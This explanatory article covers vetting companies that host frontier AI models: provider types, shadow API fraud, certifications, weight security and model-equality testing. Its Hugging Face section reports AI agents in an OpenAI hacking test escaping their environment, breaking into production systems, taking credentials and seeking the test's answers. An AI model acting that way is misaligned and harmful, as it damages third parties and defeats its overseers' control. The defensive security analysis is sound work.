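# Vetting and trusting the companies that host frontier AI models

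## Who hosts frontier models, and what others must trust them to do

A provider, or host, is a company that runs AI models for other people or rents out machines for others to run them on. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need large numbers of specialised chips that few organisations own, so most people who use them rely on someone else's hardware. That hardware may belong to the developer (the organisation that trained the model), a cloud company, or a firm the customer has never heard of. Vetting a provider means establishing who it is and whether it keeps its promises about the model, the data passing through its machines and the other customers it lets in.

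A trained model is at bottom an enormous collection of numbers, its weights. Scientific American, in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, likens them to dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict and generate text. Running the finished model to get an answer out of it is inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do that, whatever the developer thinks of it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models closed, on their own servers and those of a few chosen hosts. Other developers post theirs for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. (Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source: the developer may still keep the training data and the model's history to itself.)

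### From the customer to the chip

Suppose an insurance company wants to summarise a claim using Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. Its software sends the text to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider answers requests for a named model. If the insurer bought access through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, two companies share the work. Microsoft handles identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks AI, a specialist firm, supplies the inference software and computing capacity, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

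The serving software cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and that customers pay for. It runs them through the model's weights, spread over many chips, to generate a reply, then sends the reply back by the route the question took. Moonshot never has to handle the request. Another company may well be involved, because a firm that sells inference can rent its chips from the owner of a data centre. The insurer sees only a model name, an answer and a bill.

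### Kinds of provider

Six arrangements cover most of the market. They differ in who has the weights, who can read what customers type, and who can refuse to serve them.

| Kind of provider | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can cut a customer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, sometimes on rented machines | The developer | The developer |
| Large cloud reselling a closed model | The cloud, in a copy the developer delivers | The cloud; for some models the developer too | The cloud, and the developer where its contract allows |
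| Rented-GPU company | The tenant, on the company's hardware | The tenant; the company controls the machines physically | The company, or a government that withholds a licence |
| Inference provider for open-weight models | The provider, like anyone who downloads them | The provider | The provider, though the customer can go to a rival |
| Router | The providers behind it | The router and whichever provider it picks | The router or that provider |
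| Shadow API | Someone upstream, undocumented | The reseller and someone upstream | The reseller, or the upstream source if it notices |

A service's name does not always show which row it belongs in. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude models in two ways, and a purchase order for "Claude on AWS" could mean either. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the machines that run the model, sets the usage limits and processes the prompts. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does all three and its own usage policy applies, while AWS handles login and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic runs this service on AWS infrastructure, so even a developer's own service can run in another company's data centers.

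The difference matters to a buyer's security team because certifications apply to the company that operates the system. A Bedrock customer can rely on AWS's full set, including FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security. A customer of the Anthropic-run service relies on Anthropic's own audit reports, according to AWS's *Build AI agents that scale*.

A single cloud can also occupy several rows. Bedrock added six open-weight models in February 2026, including an earlier Kimi (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026), and OpenAI's closed flagship in September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). For a closed model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, with a separate account for each developer in each region (AWS, *Data protection*, April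 2026). This keeps the developer from seeing customers' prompts, but the developer also gives up the ability to monitor its own model there.

Companies known in the trade as neoclouds rent out time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The tenant brings the model weights, installs the serving software and can serve its own customers. Lambda, one such company, publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on 16 of its GPUs. A neocloud may know little about what a tenant does with the GPUs beyond the size of the bill and the pattern of use. A tenant who handles sensitive data has to trust the neocloud not to look at it.

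Inference providers for open-weight models run the models for their customers and charge by the token. They can get the weights without any relationship with the developer. Telnyx (2026) was selling access to Kimi K3 the day after Moonshot released the weights. Because such a firm runs the model itself, it can watch for abuse in ways the developer cannot once the weights are public. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, likewise treats hosts that run inference as equal to application developers in their ability to monitor use.

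A router passes each request to an inference provider and discloses which one. Its customers therefore have two companies to vet, the router and the provider, and the provider can change from one request to the next. A shadow API, by contrast, resells access to a closed model without documenting where the access comes from, so the buyer cannot know who else reads the prompts or whether they reach the promised model.

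### Why open weights still need a host

Kimi K3 shows why people mostly still need to trust a provider with a frontier model, even when anyone can download it. Moonshot unveiled the model in mid-July 2026 and within three days stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Scientific American reported. It published the weights on 27 July. K3 scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, but a British test found its cyber skills far behind theirs, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, in October.

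K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and uses about 104 billion of them for any one token. Stored at 16 bits each, a common precision for AI models, the parameters would take up about 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* specifies that the model was released in quantized form, with most weights stored at 4 bits. Quantization rounds a model's numbers to lower precision, which saves memory and money but can change the model's output. Moonshot trained K3 with this rounding in place to limit the damage, so a host that serves it at 4 bits is running the model as released, not cutting corners. A host that quantized it further would be serving an altered version.

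Even with its weights rounded, Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), all of which must fit in the chips' memory at once. The makers of vLLM, open-source software for serving models, recommend eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of AMD's MI355X, or at least 16 of Nvidia's slightly older B200s. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) adds that the model "can barely fit" in a single B300 server.

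K3 can also run on older chips. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, ran it on 32 H100s at $64 an hour. This was a single demonstration by the vendor itself, but it suggests that running one copy of the model would cost about $46,000 for a 30-day month. Moonshot was charging $15 per million output tokens. Ignoring input charges, an organisation would have to use more than four million output tokens an hour, day and night, before renting that cluster became cheaper than paying list price. A bank or a government department might do it for privacy, but most customers will not.

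Willison found that OpenRouter, a router, listed seven providers of K3 on the day of release. By 5 October, the price tracker ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26. The entries vary widely in price, speed and reliability, and at least one has no figure for the precision at which the host runs the model. A buyer comparing them has to take each company's word that it runs the same model as the others. Open weights give that buyer a choice of hosts, and a reference copy that somebody with enough hardware can use to check them. Closed models offer neither to the same degree.

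Moonshot AI keeps some control over larger hosts through its licence for K3. A business that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement before using it commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Internal use is exempt, as are routers that only relay requests to models hosted by others. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud that resells models already exceeds it. In September Bedrock added K3 under a revenue-sharing arrangement, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026). But Moonshot cannot turn off a copy of the model, so it can enforce the licence only against hosts it can find and sue.

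### The parties that have to vet a provider

Customers who buy inference must trust the provider to run the model they paid for and to keep their prompts confidential. Those prompts often contain source code, patient records or whatever else their staff paste in. Customers can send test questions and read the provider's documents, but they have no access to its machines.

The developer of a closed model has more at stake when it delivers the weights to a host, because a thief who breaks into the host's systems can steal the product of the whole training effort, and the developer cannot get the weights back under its control. The developer also depends on the host to enforce usage rules against customers it may never see. Theft of the weights is not a concern for an open-weight model, but its developer may still care how well hosts run a model that bears its name and whether they pay what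 they owe.

Governments, and the chip suppliers who answer to them, worry that the provider's customers might use rented machines to build weapons, break into networks or get round export controls. Banks have long had to address a similar concern with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which they verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. In computing, KYC means running the same checks on anyone who rents chips or buys inference.

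Moonshot had signed a $150 million contract to rent B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre from a Southeast Asian neocloud, but reportedly walked away in November 2026 after the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) relays that account from The Information, which relied on two unnamed people; Moonshot has not confirmed it. Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026) explains that the new rule considers where a customer's ultimate parent is located and provides for checks on ownership and control. The chips would have stayed in Indonesia, so the issue was who would use them, and the neocloud was the company in a position to find out.

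Moonshot is a customer for others to vet in this case, but with K3 it is a developer with reason to vet its hosts. Firms in this market often hold more than one role, which is partly why it is hard to say who is responsible for a given check.

### What they rely on

All three parties depend on a provider to do some combination of four things: serve the model it advertises, protect the weights and data in its care, screen out customers who mean harm, and report truthfully, whether in a security questionnaire, a usage bill or a filing to a regulator.

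In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues give a partly overlapping list from the regulator's perspective. They argue that companies supplying computing power can secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. They say much of this can be done with non-confidential information that providers already hold, which can reveal whether a job is training or inference and how much computing it has used. Their scheme doesn't include checking whether the right model is being served. That matters to an insurer that ordered a particular model, but a regulator looking for dangerous training runs has little reason to check it.

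True reporting differs from the other three because outsiders learn about those largely from what the provider tells them. Even a token count is hard to check from outside. When Moonshot opened talks with American clouds about a share of their K3 revenue, the method for auditing usage was still unsettled, and the clouds would be counting the usage as well as paying, as The Next Web pointed out in *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*.

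A provider can be sound on one of these and unsound on another. Bedrock is a mild but well-documented case. Its protections look strong. The certifications are demanding, and AWS said in April 2026 that developers had no access to the systems where their models run or to customers' prompts. By June, however, AWS was documenting a setting called "provider_data_share", which lets Bedrock keep a customer's data and pass it to the developer. Certain models are available only to customers who turn it on, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that AWS had broken the deal for which regulated companies and European organisations had chosen Bedrock. Yet in August AWS still promised on its product page that Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers".

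In AWS's defense, the customer has to enable the setting, enabling it does not make every model share data, and another setting prevents retention altogether. It is debatable whether a transfer the customer has switched on is a failure of protection. The sentence on the product page is harder to defend, because it was untrue for anyone using the models that require sharing, and it appeared where a buyer would be likely to look. An auditor could have examined and passed the encryption, the access controls and the locked accounts without ever seeing that sentence.

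## Checking who runs a provider and how it protects weights and data

Vetting starts with documents, because they are easy to collect and each one determines what the next should cover. A careful buyer establishes the provider's identity first and reads about its security last, because a security report is no use if it describes a different company from the one that will hold the data. A large customer can demand every document, while a small one can still learn a lot from public records.

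### The paper trail

The legal entity is the company that will sign the contract and that the buyer could sue. To identify it, the buyer should get the company's extract directly from the official register, since a PDF from the provider could have been altered. The name and number on the extract should match the contract, the invoice and the bank account. Trading names can cause innocent mismatches, but a real company can explain them in one email. If the provider won't, the buyer should stop, because there would be no identifiable company to hold to its later promises.

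A customer can also ask for a shareholder list or a declaration of beneficial ownership, which names the people who ultimately control the company, even through layers of holding companies. A private firm may reasonably decline to list every small investor, but one that won't name its controlling owner probably expects the answer to lose it the sale. The owner might compete with the customer or answer to a government the customer has reason to fear.

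To assess jurisdiction, the buyer needs to know where the provider is incorporated, where its machines are, and where the staff who can log in to them work. Providers usually publish a list of regions, and a residency clause in the contract makes the customer's choice binding. Hugging Face, best known for its public repository of open-weight models, lets customers keep certain stored files in the United States or the European Union, according to its *Hub documentation*. But the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require an American company to produce data it stores abroad, so location alone doesn't determine who can demand the files. Providers tend to be vaguest about where their support staff work, and a refusal to say often means that people in several countries have access.

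The upstream route is the path from the seller to the model. A company that hosts open-weight models can point to the public download. A reseller of a closed model needs permission from the developer or from a cloud provider that has the developer's permission. The best evidence of this is a partner list on the developer's website, which the reseller can't edit. Customers' prompts go to the reseller's supplier, so commercial secrecy doesn't justify hiding who the supplier is, though it might justify hiding the price the reseller pays. A reseller that won't name its supplier may well have one that would cut it off if it knew about the reselling.

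A provider's subprocessor list names the subcontractors that handle personal data for it. EU data protection law (the GDPR) requires a company that handles personal data for a client to get the client's authorisation before it brings in others, so a provider with European customers should have this list ready. One that can't produce it may not know where its customers' data goes. Even a candid provider can only vouch for its own handling of the data. In Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*, the company promises not to store requests or responses when it routes them to another host, and to keep debugging logs, without user data, for up to 30 days. It refers customers to each host's own data policy, which they need to read to learn how the company running the model handles their data.

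The contract should cover how long the provider keeps prompts, whether it trains on them, how quickly it reports a breach, what the customer may audit, and what happens if the provider changes hands. Much of this depends on what the customer pays. Hugging Face offers a GDPR data processing agreement through its enterprise subscription, according to its *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation*. Customers on cheaper plans don't get that agreement, but this is no reason to suspect concealment. Large clouds also routinely refuse to negotiate individual terms. A provider that won't commit to any deadline for reporting a breach is more worrying, because it leaves itself free not to disclose one.

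The last step is to review the security evidence, which is mostly audit reports that providers release under a confidentiality agreement. Some providers display a certification logo but won't share the report behind it on any terms, and the buyer should treat that logo as advertising.

### Seventeen services that would fail

The best evidence that checking a company's identity and suppliers matters comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), in which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany investigated shadow APIs.

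They found the services by searching the code behind other people's research. They began with 2,113 papers that had published code and been accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these projects, 92 called a language model over the internet, and 21 of those sent requests to a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for other projects using the same addresses, collected any new addresses from them, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They ended with 17 services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Papers linked to the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations.

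Zhang and colleagues classed a service as a shadow API if it sold indirect access to closed models using its own credentials, bypassed the developer's regional restrictions, and did not document its upstream route. A documented channel, by contrast, typically has a verifiable company behind it, a registration number, terms of service and corporate invoices. They excluded Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and OpenRouter, which disclose their routes, and software that only relays a user's own key. They also ignored test results when deciding which services to include, so the later finding of odd answers did not result from selecting services that gave them.

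Individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Three services published terms of service that named no legal entity the terms could bind. Eleven ran on free software that lets almost anyone pool and resell access keys, which helps explain how a single person can set up such a service. Four had shut down by the time the team finished writing. The researchers who used these services often had few alternatives, since many worked in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access. The study doesn't treat their choice as misconduct.

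The team then bought access to three popular services, which it calls A, E and H, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025, for a total of 24 endpoints. Fingerprint tests, which use patterns in a model's output to identify it, pointed to a different model from the one advertised at 11 endpoints (45.83%). Another three matched the advertised model but gave answers unusually far from the official ones. At A and E, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and A charged OpenAI's full GPT-5 price for it.

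The 45.83% figure is not a rate of cheating, because four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one on sale. GPT-5-mini at H, for instance, matched the full GPT-5. The test may have confused closely related models, or a reseller may have sent several product names to one model for convenience. Customers could lose out even then, since A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash while apparently serving its successor. The cases where a premium model looked like a small free one are much harder to explain innocently.

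On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through three shadow APIs. Yet the fingerprint test correctly identified the model at all three. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model but switched off or shortened its reasoning step to save money. The three shadow API scores were within a percentage point of one another, so the resellers may plausibly have copied one another's settings or shared a supplier, though the study can't establish either. The drop was specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as GPT-5-mini gave results consistent with the official service on 92% to 95% of the same questions.

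The researchers treat a fingerprint match as probabilistic evidence about which model answered, not as evidence of the operator's intent. They don't extend their results to the 14 services they left untested, and a reseller can change its supplier the day after a test. They checked their method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, where it gave the right verdict 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But the trial covered only three kinds of swap, so the real error rate could be higher.

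Across the 24 endpoints, more expensive services lost at least as much accuracy as cheap ones. The study takes this as refuting the idea that a higher price buys a more faithful service. With so few endpoints and such wide error margins, it is better to say only that the study found no link between price and accuracy loss.

A buyer who insisted on a verifiable company would have ruled out 15 of the services in an afternoon. H would have passed because it had a Chinese registration and took payment as a company, yet it failed four of its eight fingerprint tests. E, which an individual ran, failed two. The buyer would also have had to ask H where its models came from.

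### What the certificates cover

A provider that passes those checks will usually offer certificates as proof of its security. Three are common, and they differ in who awards them, what the assessor examines and how long the result is valid.

SOC 2 is a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines the provider's controls against criteria for security and, if the provider opts in, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures. Hugging Face describes its repository as "SOC2 Type 2 certified", as most of the industry would, but strictly the auditor issues an opinion, which can include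 reservations. The buyer should first check that the system description includes the inference service, then check which subcontractors' controls the auditor left out. The report covers only a past period. If that period ended in March and the customer signs in October, no independent auditor has examined the controls for the seven months between, and providers tend to cover those months with a letter they write themselves.

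ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body certifies that a company has a working system for identifying its risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between. Because it covers how the company manages security, a certified company can still have accepted a risk that its customer would not. The certificate may also cover the head office but not the GPU cluster. A useful companion to it is the Statement of Applicability, in which the company lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the others.

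FedRAMP, the US government programme, is the most prescriptive of the three. It sets baselines according to how much harm a breach could do, and the High baseline, which AWS advertises for Bedrock, has about 400 controls. Under the traditional process, an independent assessor tests the service, a federal agency authorises it, and the provider then reports on vulnerabilities continuously and is reassessed every year. The authorisation applies to a named service within a defined boundary, so it may not cover a recently added model or feature.

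A provider could meet all three and still have an endpoint that serves the wrong model. SOC 2's processing integrity criteria come closest to addressing this, since they cover whether a system does its work completely and accurately, but they are optional. All three also depend heavily on assessors whom the provider pays. None of them shows how strong an attacker the provider could keep out, which is the main question for a developer worried about its weights.

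### RAND's five levels

The American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
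| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state's cyber agency | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

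The sums are rough estimates of the attacker's spending, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of defence. RAND's team thought that a developer could reach the lower levels with known good practice, while SL5 would need advances that weren't yet available and probably help from national security agencies. The scale gives developers and hosts shared terms for describing security, but it doesn't include inspections, so a company that claims SL3 is giving its own assessment unless it brings in someone to test it.

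Developers have used that language selectively. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends RAND levels for models that cross particular thresholds of dangerous capability. These levels are targets, and the recommendation doesn't show that Google's systems meet them today. Anthropic activated a stricter security standard called ASL-3 in May 2025 and described it in its own terms. The standard aims to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not state programmes that target the company specifically. Loosely read, that aim is around SL3, but the two scales don't correspond exactly.

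Hosts mostly advertise the older certificates. Hugging Face lists SOC 2 and GDPR compliance, and AWS leads with FedRAMP for Bedrock. None of these converts into a RAND level. That is awkward for a developer that has spent heavily on its own defences, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and will go for the easiest one to reach. If the developer's servers could resist a state agency but its host's could resist only a freelance criminal, the model is about as safe as it is at the host.

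### Before closed weights leave the developer

A developer about to hand over closed weights therefore needs answers that no standard certificate contains.

A developer should first ask the provider how many people in each role can read its model's weights, including those who administer the underlying machines and any outside contractors who repair them. No one should be able to open the weight files alone. A developer without access to the accounts where its model runs, as on Bedrock, can still ask for a log of every access to the weights. The host may fairly refuse to share records that cover other customers, but it has no comparable reason to withhold records of access to the developer's own weights.

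The developer should next find out which machines hold the decrypted weights and who controls the key. Encryption on disks and networks is standard, but it protects the weights only until the model is used, because ordinary chips can't compute with encrypted weights. In the strongest arrangement, the developer keeps the key and releases it only to hardware that has proved, through remote attestation, what software it is running. Unplanned copies are a particular problem, such as a backup, a file that a crashing server writes out for engineers to examine, or a spare copy in a region the host has stopped using.

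Limiting outgoing traffic gives a host more time to notice a theft of model weights, and it need not interfere with normal use because frontier models are enormous and their answers are small. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a closed model as large as Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download in about three and a half hours. If the host limited outgoing traffic from those machines to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than two weeks. That limit would still leave room for roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text every second, before overheads. RAND's team recommended physical limits on bandwidth for much the same reason. A developer can ask what the limit is, who can raise it and who is alerted when traffic approaches it. Better still, it can ask to place a worthless file of the same size beside the real one and hire a team to try to get it out.

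The contract has to cover the rest by setting a deadline in hours for reporting a suspected theft, capping the number of copies, and requiring proof of deletion when the arrangement ends. A host too small to provide any of this may still be a good place to run an open-weight model.

### Hugging Face under attack

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had been running the agents in an internal test of hacking ability, and they had escaped their test environment. They got in on Saturday 11 July and had access for about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut them off on the 13th, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

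Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company had found no sign of tampering with public models, and its checks on the software it distributes found no problems. It didn't yet know whether the intruders had reached customers' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens in the meantime. The disclosure was quick and fairly candid for a breach notice, but it was preliminary, and a customer that didn't check for updates would have missed the answer about whether its own data had been reached.

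According to a later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to the hacking test. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the test's answers. They had also read some operational records of customers' search queries. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the figure of five is easy to misread because it covers only customer content. The agents had also obtained internal credentials and moved through several of the company's clusters. By Hugging Face's account, customers lost little, but that seems to be due in large part to what the agents happened to be looking for.

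Two and a half days is ample time for a thief to copy the weights of a 1.56-terabyte model over a fast connection. Under the limit of 10 megabits per second, the thief would have copied about a sixth of them.

The company's list of repairs helps show what had been missing. It closed the weakness that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The last repair suggests that weekend alarms had previously taken longer to reach a responder, and a customer could have asked about that beforehand.

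The record of the breach is also incomplete. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents, which includes only the actions investigators recovered. They relied partly on the agents' own logs, which they retrieved from a machine outside the company and matched against Hugging Face's records. A more careful intruder might have left much less evidence.

Hugging Face also could not tell at first who had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, after the disclosure, to ask whether OpenAI had been affected too. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that four days later OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials its investigation had found, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security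 company, to validate its understanding of what the agents had done, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how they had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). This breach has therefore had far more outside scrutiny than most, but much of it concerns OpenAI's agents. A customer of Hugging Face would learn more from an equally independent review of Hugging Face's defences. Hugging Face did hire outside forensic specialists and promised to review its security policies.

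When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack records, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of malicious commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the refusal to the providers' inability to verify that the records came from the victim's own systems. OpenMined develops technology for that kind of verification, so it has an interest in this explanation, but Hugging Face gave a similar account. Few vetting questionnaires would have raised this problem, but a customer can reasonably ask a host which tools it would use to investigate a break-in and whether it has tried them on realistic evidence.

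A customer could have found an earlier incident beforehand. *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for sharing AI apps, and suspected that outsiders had reached some users' stored secrets. The company revoked the exposed tokens and notified the authorities. One earlier breach is a good reason to ask what the host changed afterwards and to request evidence, but it is a weak reason to reject the host, particularly as a competitor with a clean record may only have failed to notice or disclose its own breach. The SOC 2 report would have helped less, because an intruder can get in through something the listed controls don't cover, even if an auditor correctly found that those controls worked for a year.

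### A new owner after the checks

Shortly after the breach, on 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). A customer who vetted Hugging Face in August would have correctly recorded it as an independent business, but within weeks that record was becoming outdated. The company's latest funding round had included AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, three of Nvidia's competitors, according to *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

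The change affects those same competitors most. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), chip designers use Hugging Face to test and tune models for their hardware. They would now be doing so on a platform owned by the market leader. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting every model builder and other companies' chips, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. Those promises concern openness, but a rival with private files on the platform would also want to know who at Nvidia could see them, and would want the answer in its contract, so that it could enforce the terms.

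There is still time to ask, because Nvidia doesn't expect to complete its purchase of Hugging Face until the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries often end without action, and a competition regulator is concerned with the market, so it has no particular reason to protect one customer's files.

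In a similar case, SpaceX bought the parent company of Cursor, a coding service that offered OpenAI's models. OpenAI then announced that it would withdraw the models from November 2026, saying it couldn't be sure that the new owner would honour the contract, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI and SpaceX's Elon Musk are bitter rivals, so security may not have been the only motive. OpenAI could withdraw because it was supplying the models from its own systems. A developer that has placed its weights with a host is in a weaker position when the host changes hands. It needs a clause, agreed at the start, that obliges the host to give notice before a sale closes and lets the developer pull out and have every copy deleted before the new owner takes over.

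## Testing from outside whether the advertised model is served

Asking an endpoint which model it is running proves little, because the reply is generated text that the host can dictate with hidden instructions. Even an accurate reply is unlikely to mention that the host has quantized the model or gone back to an earlier version. Benchmark scores are more informative, although a cheaper model may match the original on a short test and still do worse at the customer's work.

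Better tests use many answers. A language model picks each token at random, favouring likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. An endpoint serving the advertised model can therefore give a different answer every time, so one odd reply doesn't prove that the model was swapped. The distribution of answers, meaning which answers are possible and how often each comes up, should stay the same. The customer therefore collects one sample of answers from the endpoint and another from a reference, a copy of the model that it has reason to trust, and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. The customer can run its own reference copy of an open-weight model, but for a closed model it has to use the developer's own service or an authorised cloud.

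A test of this kind can raise a false alarm by flagging an endpoint that serves the advertised model, or it can miss one that doesn't. Its power is the chance that it flags an endpoint that differs from the reference. Power means little without the false-alarm rate, because a test that flagged every endpoint would have perfect power.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a standard statistical tool. In the main set-up, the auditor asks the model to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia in five languages. The auditor collects about ten continuations of each fragment from both the endpoint and the reference, 250 from each, and cuts them off at 50 tokens.

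The next step is to measure how alike the answers are. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they match. Averaging over pairs gives the similarity among the endpoint's own answers (E), among the reference's answers (R), and between the two groups (B). The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is E + R − 2B. If one model wrote everything, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. Answers from a substitute tend to resemble one another more than they resemble the reference's, which lowers B. With averages of 12 matching positions inside each group and 9 between them, for instance, the MMD would be 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. (Gao and colleagues rescale the counts, so their values are small fractions.)

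An MMD of 6 could still be due to chance, which the auditor can check with a permutation test. The auditor pools all 500 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 250 and computes the MMD again, repeating this several hundred times to see how large the MMD gets by chance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce an MMD as large as the original, the auditor rejects the claim that the two sources are the same. An endpoint that serves the advertised model would fail this test about one time in twenty.

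In simulations with access to the tokens themselves, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several quantized copies and a watermarked one, whose word choices carried a hidden statistical mark. Commercial endpoints often return plain text, on which the test was weaker. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, it detected a 4-bit copy every time but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an endpoint serving the unmodified model. When the provider had swapped in another model altogether, power was 100% for every pair of models tested except some within the Llama family, where it fell to about 75%.

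Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that sold four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as faithful to the advertised model, set the false-alarm rate at 1%, and repeated each test on ten samples. An endpoint failed if at least half the tests rejected it. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. All the endpoints run by Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The team discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that it showed no provider the results before publication.

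The 35% failure rate is good evidence that hosts were changing models without telling customers, since only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect the output. It doesn't show how many were cheating, because a watermark or a badly implemented temperature setting would also cause a failure. A change in distribution also doesn't always mean worse answers. On a set of coding problems, the size of the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. But some gaps were large, and Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

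A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. Together AI, one of the two companies that disclosed a change, disclosed quantization. If the audited endpoints were quantized, the test missed it.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A provider can easily notice an auditor sending the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) presents a test that sends each prompt only once. The auditor needs a copy of the model on their own hardware, so the test works only for models with open weights.

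For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy, then scores all 101 for predictability. For each position in an answer, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so more predictable answers score lower.

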